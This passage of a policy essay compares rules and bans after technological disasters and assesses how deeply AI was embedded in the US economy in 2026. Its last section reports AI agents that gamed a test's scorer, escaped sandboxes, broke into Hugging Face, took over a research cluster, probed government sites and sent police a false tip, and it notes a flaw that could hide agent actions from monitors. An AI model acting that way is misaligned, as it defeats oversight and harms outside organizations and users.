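| Interest group politics | Concentrated | Concentrated | Workplace safety, with unions against employers |
| Majoritarian politics | Spread out | Spread out | The first US antitrust law |

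Many safety rules are examples of entrepreneurial politics. Millions of people each gain a little safety and a few companies pay, so the companies have much more reason to lobby than the public does. Such laws pass when somebody rouses the public, as Ralph Nader did over cars. Melnick cites the political scientist Douglas Arnold, who explains how Nader did this without organizing consumers. Nader labeled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, reporters spread the labels, and challengers used them against incumbents. After he had done this several times, the threat was usually enough to sway members.

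Melnick adds that the public is easiest to rouse when somebody else, preferably somebody rich, seems likely to pay. This may be the most important reason disasters lead to rules more often than bans. Voters could demand padded dashboards and expect General Motors to pay for them, but a ban on cars would have taken away their own cars. Banning an entrenched technology hurts its producers heavily and almost everybody else noticeably, so few people are left to campaign for a ban. Wilson wrote about regulation in general, so applying his theory to bans is an inference.

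The theory fits Louisiana's fight against the drilling moratorium, but it seems to fail in Germany, where the utilities were well organized, faced large losses and still had to close their reactors. The terms of the closure help explain this, since the agreement of 2000 let the utilities recover most of their investment, and they later received compensation. A government can weaken opposition to a ban by compensating companies for part of their losses.

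*Assessing the Lay of the Land* criticizes Wilson for treating the distribution of costs as given, when politicians decide it as they write the law. It focuses instead on whether each side is organized well enough to reward and punish politicians. After a disaster, a reliable tactic for organized opponents of a new rule is to ask for more study until the public loses interest.

Once a halt is in force, however, delay hurts the industry. Airlines with grounded DC-10s and oil companies with idle rigs lost money every week, so they had reason to accept new rules quickly if doing so would end the halt. A short, partial halt may therefore help a regulator get a strict safety rule.

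### Repairable faults

How long a halt lasts depends heavily on whether investigators can trace the accident to a repairable part. The DC-10 was back in service within six weeks. Faults confined to one part also help regulators in court. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* traces the car safety agency's turn from standards to recalls largely to court decisions. A defect in one model is probably easier to prove than the need for a standard that covers every car.

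The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some accidents have no such part. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a review of the book for a course, explains the two properties he thought made a system dangerous. Interactive complexity means that separate small failures can combine in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that trouble in one place spreads quickly to others.

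Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island reactor, where four failures coincided in the first 13 seconds. He called this a system accident, unlike one in which a part fails and the consequences follow a predictable course. American nuclear plants reported about 3,000 mishaps a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these were serious enough to call accidents, and that 5 to 10% of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

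If Perrow is right, repairing the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island protects a plant from a repeat of that accident but not from the next unexpected combination of failures. Engineers often add backup equipment after an accident, which gives the plant more parts that can interact. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) accepts the point about backups but argues that engineers have better methods, such as replacing a dangerous material with a safe one or separating processes so that trouble cannot spread. DuPont did something similar when it used up its methyl isocyanate as fast as it made it.

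Whether a technology can be repaired explains how long halts last much better than it explains bans. Germany closed its reactors even though engineers had found out what failed at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and even though the German reactors did not share Chernobyl's Soviet design. Chemical companies are still allowed to store large quantities of poisons that no repair can make harmless.

### Victims

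Perrow divided accident victims into four groups: workers on the site, users such as passengers, bystanders, and future generations. He cared most about bystanders and future generations because they get little or nothing from a dangerous plant and never agreed to the risk. He left out workers when he judged how catastrophic a technology could be.

If governments felt the same way, they would act more harshly when an accident kills bystanders, and some of the evidence fits this. Mine explosions never led to a serious proposal to ban coal, but after coal smoke killed thousands of Londoners, Parliament let councils restrict smoky fuels. Nuclear accidents also threaten people who live nearby. But Bhopal killed more bystanders within days than any other accident in the table, and governments mostly responded with safety rules. American pedestrians were also bystanders when cars first killed them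 in large numbers, yet they ended up with much of the blame.

The number of deaths is also a poor guide to how much people fear a technology. Perrow discusses surveys in which experts and laypeople rated 30 activities. The two groups largely agreed on which risks were voluntary, familiar or dreaded, but not on how dangerous the activities were overall. Experts seemed to go by the expected number of deaths, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, possible catastrophe and harm to future generations. This helps explain why nuclear power aroused more opposition than coal, although coal had killed far more people.

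### Support from industry

Companies sometimes want regulation. Early in the twentieth century, some coal operators wanted uniform mining laws because strict state laws put them at a disadvantage. According to Melnick, a firm that sells in many states may also prefer one national rule to fifty, and a firm that has already paid for safer equipment does not want its competitors excused from doing the same.

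Industry support explains these rules less well than it seems to. Melnick warns that a company may back a rule only because it has given up hope of avoiding regulation and wants the least costly kind. Companies also fight many rules that apply equally to all their competitors. According to an abstract from NCJRS, a US government reference service, General Motors joined other carmakers between 1974 and 1977 to defeat a requirement for restraints that protect passengers automatically, such as air bags. The chemical industry fought a general duty to consider safer technology. Industry support can speed up a rule that suits the industry, but Congress passed the 1969 mining law despite operators' warnings that stricter regulation would make them uncompetitive.

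### Opponents in place before the disaster

Prior opposition best explains why similar countries treated nuclear power differently. Germany's Greens had first entered the national parliament 28 years before Fukushima, and a phase-out law already existed when the disaster happened. In Britain, both main parties supported nuclear power when Chernobyl exploded, so opponents had no large party to work through.

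A disaster can also create opponents. Roush's doctoral thesis, *Catastrophe and Control* (1994), covers two New York blackouts, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl. Roush argues that each event revealed much about how the system worked and who controlled it, and that citizens used this information to demand safety improvements and a say in decisions. But new movements need time to grow. Japan's largest protests came more than a year after Fukushima, and the government's goal of ending nuclear power was dropped after the next election.

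The two countries in the table that closed a whole industry had both affordable substitutes and opponents strong enough to influence the government. Britain lacked such opponents. Sweden had them, but it depended so heavily on its reactors that it kept postponing their closure. Lithuania does not fit the pattern because the demand for closure came from outside the country. It is easy to find a pattern in so few countries when the results are already known.

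### Perrow's grid

Perrow drew a chart with a technology's potential for catastrophe on one axis and the cost of the alternatives on the other, and divided it into three regions with curves.

| Perrow's advice | Catastrophic potential and cost of alternatives | Some of the technologies he placed there | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons | Mostly kept both |
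| Restrict | Somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives | Some shipping, DNA research | Tightened rules for oil tankers, relaxed them for DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety | Roughly as he advised |

The chart is advice, not a prediction of what governments will do. In the book's closing passage, quoted in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, Perrow urges readers to abandon some technologies, redesign others whatever the short-run cost, and regulate others even though regulation is imperfect.

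Governments departed from the advice most often on nuclear power. One reason is that the cost of alternatives differs by country, so a single chart cannot suit every country. In 1985 Italy could have given up its reactors with little trouble, while France would have lost most of its electricity. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law also found Perrow's economics vague. He conceded that abandoning nuclear power would cause "serious" economic disruption but did not estimate how much.

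The review also fairly criticizes Perrow for leaving ordinary pollution out of his measure of catastrophe. He thought safe coal plants could help replace reactors, but coal smoke harms people every day without any accident, and Germany burned more fossil fuel for a few years after it began closing reactors. Comparisons between a technology and its alternatives should include the harm the alternatives do in normal use.

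Governments had better evidence about DNA research than Perrow did. In the 1970s scientists feared that splicing genes from one organism into another might create new diseases, and regulators imposed strict precautions. Morone and Woodhouse recount that researchers then tested some worst cases in the laboratory. The results were reassuring, and regulators relaxed the rules in stages. The Christian Science Monitor's *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, a review of their book, notes that the public dispute faded as scientists came to agree on the dangers, which they never did about nuclear power.

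Perrow also misjudged two technologies that he advised governments to tolerate. He expected accidents at chemical plants to kill hundreds of people at most, but Bhopal killed thousands in the year his book appeared. By his own reasoning, plants like Bhopal's should have moved closer to his "restrict" category. He thought competition would keep airlines from becoming safer, but in 2018–22 passengers took nearly 40 times as many flights for each death as in 1968–77.

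### A simple model

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off behind Perrow's chart explicit. Suppose a government must choose between a safety rule and a ban, and consider four quantities:

- *p* is the chance of a disaster in any year if use continues under the new rules.
- *L* is the loss from one disaster.
- *R* is the yearly cost of the rules.
- *B* is the yearly cost of a ban, meaning what people lose by using a substitute or going without.

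With rules, the average yearly loss is p × L + R. With a ban it is B. Rules are cheaper as long as p × L + R is less than B. Subtracting R from both sides and dividing by L gives the condition

p < (B − R) / L

The right-hand side is the highest yearly chance of disaster at which rules still cost less than a ban. The numbers below are invented for illustration and can be in any unit of money.

| Cost of ban (B) | Cost of rules (R) | Loss from a disaster (L) | Highest acceptable p | Roughly |
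|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | One disaster in 20 years |
| 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.45 | Nearly one every two years |
| 500 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.0045 | One in 220 years |

Entrenchment makes a ban more costly. If the cost rises from 100 to 500, the government will accept nine times the risk. If the possible loss then becomes a hundred times larger, the acceptable risk falls to a hundredth of that level, and a ban can be cheaper even for a technology that people rely on heavily.

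Wider use can raise or lower the threshold. As more people depend on a technology, a ban costs more, but a single failure may also harm more people. If B − R and L both double, the threshold doesn't change. Greater dependence favors rules only if the cost of doing without the technology grows faster than the damage a failure could do.

The model's largest weakness is that nobody knows *p*. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that managers put the risk of catastrophe at about one in 100,000 flights, while engineers put it at one in 100 or 200. If these were yearly chances, the managers' figure would be far below the threshold in the last row of the table and the engineers' figure would be above it. The Columbia review cites a 1985 estimate by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gave at least even odds of an American accident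 worse than Three Mile Island by 2005. No such accident happened, but one missed forecast at even odds is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

The size of the loss may be equally uncertain. Issues in Science and Technology's *Thinking about the indeterminate* points out that economists cannot work out the best use of resources when risk analysts cannot estimate how large a threat is. The economic model also treats a rare catastrophe as equivalent to frequent small accidents with the same average loss. Many people reject this, partly because nobody can learn from a mistake that destroys too much.

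The choice between a rule and a ban leaves out who pays, although Wilson's theory suggests that this often decides the outcome. It also leaves out time. Banning British coal power would have been very expensive in 1952, but ending it in 2024 cost little because other sources had replaced nearly all of it. The choice also leaves out partial halts, such as grounding a single aircraft type, which are often the better option.

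### Technologies that did not survive

Most of the industries in the table were already large when their worst accidents happened, which is partly why those disasters became famous. Few people remember technologies that governments stopped before they became industries, such as the pesticide leptophos. Historians who study mainly the technologies that survived may underestimate how often disasters end a technology.

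Research on crises has the same selection problem. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Recalibrating risk* that they chose oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that were typically followed by regulatory change, because they wanted to know how rules change after a crisis. They do not claim that every crisis brings regulation, and suggest Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings as possible exceptions. Regulation can also come without a crisis, as it did when Congress created its acid rain program in 1990.

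Selection could also confuse cause and effect, because some technologies may have become entrenched by being fairly safe or easy to repair. In that case, governments chose rules because the risk was low (a small *p*), and the cost of a ban mattered less than it seems. Aviation may be an example, since people would have flown much less if crashes had stayed as common as in the 1920s.

Two kinds of evidence reduce the problem of choosing cases after their outcomes are known. Nuclear power allows a comparison of how many countries responded to the same accident, including those that closed their reactors. Marginal technologies such as passenger airships show what happens when little depends on the technology that failed. A fuller test would list technologies before their disasters and record what became of each.

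Morone and Woodhouse asked why nuclear power, toxic chemicals and other risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They at first assumed that the government had regulated these technologies badly, but they concluded that regulators had developed a sensible approach, often without noticing it. Regulators put protections in place early and leaned toward caution. They then tested the risks, dealt with the most serious ones first and adjusted the rules as they learned more.

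The evidence includes the accident at Three Mile Island, which gave people living within 50 miles an average dose of less than 1% of the radiation they receive naturally each year. It also includes pesticide residues in American food. In 1970, residues of DDT and similar chemicals came uncomfortably close to the official limit, but the intake of malathion, a newer type of pesticide, was later below 1% of its limit.

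Another argument for rules over bans is that a ban prevents most of the learning from mistakes as well as the damage. Morone and Woodhouse consider prohibition usually impractical, and cleaning up after a catastrophe is never enough, so regulators need an approach between the two. They can learn by trial and error if mistakes are bearable and come to light soon. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, regulators should first add protections that limit the damage and then proceed by trial and error.

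Morone and Woodhouse concede that the country may have been lucky, or that some of the harm may not have appeared yet. The Los Angeles Times review *Warding Off Technological Calamities* objects that they deliberately left out politics, although how safe is safe enough is a political question. The objection is strong, because the fights over mine inspections and deepwater drilling were largely about who would bear the cost of caution. Morone and Woodhouse also looked only at threats that might kill thousands of people a year, and the five they chose did not include cars, even though cars were killing more than 40,000 Americans a year.

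Their weakest case involved fossil fuels, the most entrenched technology they studied. In 1988 they wrote that the United States was burning fossil fuels as if the greenhouse effect posed no threat, and that those who wanted precautions bore the burden of proof. They doubted that governments could deal with a global risk so closely tied to people's way of life. No single accident had forced a decision, and the country had neither banned fossil fuels nor adopted a safety rule to limit the warming they cause.

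## How deeply AI is embedded in the economy in late 2026

American homes, factories and vehicles have run on fossil fuels for generations, while most of the AI that companies now pay for is less than four years old. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists who track the spread of AI mostly count generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, and usually leave out older kinds, such as the programs banks use to spot card fraud.

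AI has a great many users and enormous investment, but it does only a small part of the country's work, and people can still do most of that part without it.

### Users and tasks

In early December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). It had announced one billion active users in July (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

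About 61% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on a national survey. Among people with jobs, 40.5% used it for work. They spent 5.3% of all American working hours using it and estimated that it saved 2.1% of hours.

*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May, up from 40.7% the previous November. By August, the share had fallen back to its November level. Summer vacations or sampling error may explain part of the drop.

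Most people who use AI at work use it less than daily. In August, 53% of employees used it at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but only 8 to 17% in most other industries.

Kemp (2026) reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that workers mainly use AI for writing, research and solving problems, while those who use it for coding and automation report the largest productivity gains. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think.

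A quarter of US workplaces use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Executives perceive larger productivity gains than those measured, according to *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues 2026).

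### Spending, borrowing and growth

Spending on AI is very large relative to the share of work AI currently does. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them, according to the economist Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). That is a larger share of GDP than the telecom boom reached in the late 1990s.

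It is harder to say how much of America's growth comes from AI. The government first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with investment in information-processing equipment up 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The growth estimate was later revised to 4.3%. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

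Estimates like Slok's are hard to reconcile with the trade figures. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a foreign server, statisticians add the price as investment and subtract it as an import. Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) calculate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth, partly because buyers rushed to import before a December tariff. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that AI imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI investment added.

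Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the AI boom. He assumed that 75% of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad. By his estimate, data centers alone have raised GDP by only about 0.3%. When he includes the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rise, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that these estimates come from a single model, and they leave out any productivity gains from AI.

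Companies are borrowing much of the money they spend on AI. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies, according to Bank of England estimates in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips.

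Shareholders could also lose money if AI were halted. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public on November 19 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Many Americans own some of these companies through pension funds, so a halt could affect them even if they never use AI.

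### Construction jobs and layoffs

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the usual trend in construction. It counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

Lichtenberg points out that subtracting one number from the other would be misleading. The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and staff they did not replace, while some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The construction figure is an estimate, and the work ends when the building is finished. Spending on most other nonresidential construction fell 13% over the past year after adjusting for costs, so some of the workers may have moved from building offices and factories to building data centers.

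American workers are more divided over AI than miners were over coal. Electricians building data centers would lose work if construction stopped, but a customer service agent might welcome a halt. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

### Public services and defense

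Few figures exist on AI use in public services. Government staff use chatbots for much the same drafting and research as other office workers, and could presumably go back to doing this work themselves. AI may be harder to remove from the financial system. The Bank of England warns that financial firms increasingly rely on the same technologies and providers, so a problem at one provider could affect many firms at once.

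The US military began buying from the leading AI companies only recently. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the order in court. The six-month deadline suggests that officials thought the models were too embedded to remove immediately but that other suppliers could replace them.

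### Three activities a government could halt

"Stopping AI" could mean stopping the use of released models, the training of stronger ones, or the construction of data centers. Any proposal for a pause, including those of 2026, has to specify which, and each would hurt different people.

**Using released models.** A trained model is a large file of numbers. To answer questions, a company loads the file onto chips and runs calculations, called inference. Halting use would mean ordering companies to shut down this service, and everyone who relies on it would lose it the same day.

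By a rough calculation, the loss at work would be about $350 billion a year, or six months of normal growth for the American economy. Saving 2.1% of working hours is like adding about 3.4 million people to a workforce of some 160 million. Pay and benefits make up a little over half of GDP, so the saved time is worth about 1% of GDP if it is as valuable as other working time. The figure could be too high, because workers are estimating their own savings, or too low, because it leaves out personal use and work that people would not attempt without AI.

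A complete halt on use would also be hard to enforce because some developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI use these models, according to polling that Carollo and colleagues cite, but a ban on commercial services would give people a reason to switch.

To train a stronger model, developers first run many small experiments to find better methods, then train the final model on tens of thousands of chips, as Carollo and colleagues explain. Neither step is necessary to keep an existing model running. If a government stopped both, a programmer using Claude or a student using ChatGPT would notice no change the next morning. Over time the models' knowledge would become outdated, although they could still look up recent information. A strict halt might also prevent developers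 from retraining a model to fix a newly discovered weakness, unless the order made an exception.

Investors would lose money even though sales continued, because a share price reflects expected profits, and investors in AI companies expect profits to grow. A standard formula values a company by dividing its yearly profit by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which profit grows. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and investors require 10%. With no growth, it is worth 10 / 0.10, or $100 billion. If they expect profit to grow by 5% a year forever, it is worth 10 / (0.10 − 0.05), or $200 billion. An order that ended the growth would halve the company's value without reducing this year's profit.

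The actual loss might be smaller. Profits can grow without better models, since many firms have yet to adopt existing ones. AI companies would also save money on training and could use the chips to serve customers. But lenders and shareholders have financed far more capacity than current use justifies, and the Bank of England warns that these commitments could come under strain if expected AI revenue fell.

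A halt to data center construction would leave finished data centers running. Construction workers and equipment suppliers would lose income first, and many of the suppliers are foreign. Customers would later face higher prices or limits on use if demand outgrew capacity.

Furman's model estimates that if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which he describes as "nothing resembling a recession." Furman himself questions whether that prediction is right. A model built on past data may understate the damage if lenders panic.

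Some people would gain from a halt to data center construction. Data centers have pushed up the price of memory chips and may be raising interest rates, which hurts home buyers. Neighbors object to the electricity and water the centers use. In the November 2026 elections, voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to J.P. Morgan figures cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

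The three activities depend on one another, so a halt to one would affect the others. Companies build some data centers mainly for training and would probably cancel some of them if training stopped. Stopping construction would slow training, because stronger models have usually needed more chips.

### Signs that dependence is shallow

Until very recently, firms wrote reports, answered customers and programmed computers without generative AI, and most of the people who did that work are still working. The best evidence that the older methods survive is a survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which found generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but used by fewer than half of workers in most of them. A typical user therefore has colleagues who do very similar work without it and whose methods they could copy, whereas a railroad that burned coal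 in 1907 had no similar example to follow.

In May, 65% of employees whose organizations had adopted AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had small effects on employment and productivity so far, and think the recent rise in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

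Investors lost a great deal of money on AI in the fall of 2026, but there was no wider crisis. An index of chip makers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. The Bank of England found that little of the trouble had spread to other markets, but warned that a steeper drop could force investors to sell government bonds as well. Every AI service stayed on, so the losses tested only the economy's financial dependence on AI.

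Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 AP-NORC poll. This unease may weaken resistance to a halt, but people can dislike a technology's effects and still object to losing it, as Cincinnati's voters did with cars.

### Signs that dependence is deepening

The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, 2026, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Such regular use makes a technology harder to remove. Edelman's figure covers personal use as well as work, which may be why it rose while the Harvard figure for workers fell between May and August.

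The share of employees who say their organization has integrated AI rose from 41% in the first quarter to 49% in August. The share of businesses using AI is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses forecast six months earlier, and 28% of workplaces expect to use it within the next six months.

In the long run, AI's effect on jobs may do the most to embed it in the economy. As long as a firm keeps the people who used to do a task, it can go back to the old method. Once it has stopped hiring and training them, it no longer can, and rebuilding that workforce could take years. AI's effect on hiring seems modest so far. In June, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Its economists expect displacement to grow after 2027, and Carollo and colleagues also think most of the transition lies ahead.

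Borrowing is likely to give more investors a stake in AI's growth. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027, from a wider range of lenders. Each new bond adds lenders whose repayment depends on AI revenue continuing to grow. The electric utilities Thomas Hughes studied gained momentum in a similar way, from the investors who had paid for their generators.

### AI beside coal and cars

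The table compares AI in 2026 with coal in 1907, the year of the Monongah explosion, and cars in 1923, when Cincinnati voted on speed governors. All figures are for the United States.

| Yardstick | Coal, 1907 | Cars, 1923 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a vital supply | About three quarters of energy | No single figure; about 15 million motor vehicles for 112 million people | 5.3% of working hours involve generative AI |
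| Jobs and capital | 680,492 miners, about one worker in 50 | Several hundred thousand factory workers, plus dealers and garages | Building and equipping data centers costs 2.5% of GDP a year; 319,000 construction jobs above trend |
| Substitutes | Wood, oil and water power, far too little to replace it | Railroads, streetcars and horses, all still in wide use | Doing the work by hand or with older software |
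| Users who would lose something | Most city households, railroads and factories | Car owners, and businesses that relied on their trade | About 61% of adults under 65, most of them occasional users |

AI's place in the economy in 2026 is much closer to that of cars in 1923 than to that of coal in 1907. Cars were popular and spreading fast, but older ways of travelling still worked, and a determined government could have restricted cars with tolerable disruption. AI already reaches a larger share of adults than cars did and has far more borrowed money behind it, but its users probably depend on it less than car owners depended on their cars.

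The comparison also suggests that controls on a technology can fail even when it isn't indispensable, since cars were far less entrenched than coal when Cincinnati rejected speed governors. A halt on using AI would take something from every user, as the governors would have from every driver. Opponents of a halt on training would have to rely more on investors, AI companies and people who expect to benefit from stronger models, because current users would lose nothing they already have.

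## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response to them

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused training its newest models after AI agents escaped from its tests. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser. People could keep using ChatGPT during both pauses, which affected only unreleased models. OpenAI chose to pause without a government order, and the US government's main response so far has been a set of voluntary commitments.

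### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, and did not intend them to reach the internet or one another.

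The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared system. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

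Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it or tamper with it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. The attack gained them nothing, since there was no check to evade. METR concluded that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

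OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report. The records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI tools, which they considered often unreliable. They also acknowledged that, while editing, they had thought about the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. Air crash investigators at the NTSB are in a stronger position because they do not need an airline's invitation.

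The same day, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. Some agents refused to join and called the attack unethical in their recorded reasoning. From July 13 others turned back to OpenAI's network, and on July 19 they gained full control of one of its research clusters.

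OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents caused an outage on the shared system. Security staff rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A warning about a faulty valve was missed in much the same way before the Three Mile Island accident.

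### Incidents on government websites and at Anthropic

OpenAI then reviewed its agents' past activity and found dozens of further incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI had said the July events did not affect customer data, but in some of the other incidents agents put ChatGPT users' private images on the internet. By late October the company had notified more than 100 organizations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

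The incidents on federal websites were milder than the attack on Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Other agents, without being asked, took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere.

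In July and September, Anthropic also reported incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In one case, a setup mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both cases.

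Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October 9, describes four further kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of Claude's own web tool

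Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than its earlier ones and says they had minimal effect. In one of the forms, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July. The police marked it as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

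### What the companies paused

In its first pause, soon after discovering the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which runs could restart. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success, on the newest models it planned to release.

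OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "Critical." The company tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

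On September 20 an agent escaped again. While working on an information-search task without internet access, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Five days later OpenAI announced a second pause, to last until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. Condon links that pause to the disclosures about government websites made hours earlier, but the technical report that Kahn cites attributes it to the September 20 escape.

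OpenAI resumed training on October 1, six days after the announcement, with internet access blocked. In the meantime, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and it fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, whereas the FAA decides when a grounded aircraft may fly again. The first pause resembles the voluntary withdrawal of the Comet airliner in January 1954, which ended before engineers had found the cause of the crash. OpenAI knew how its agents had escaped in July, but the September agent got out by a different route. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told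 the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

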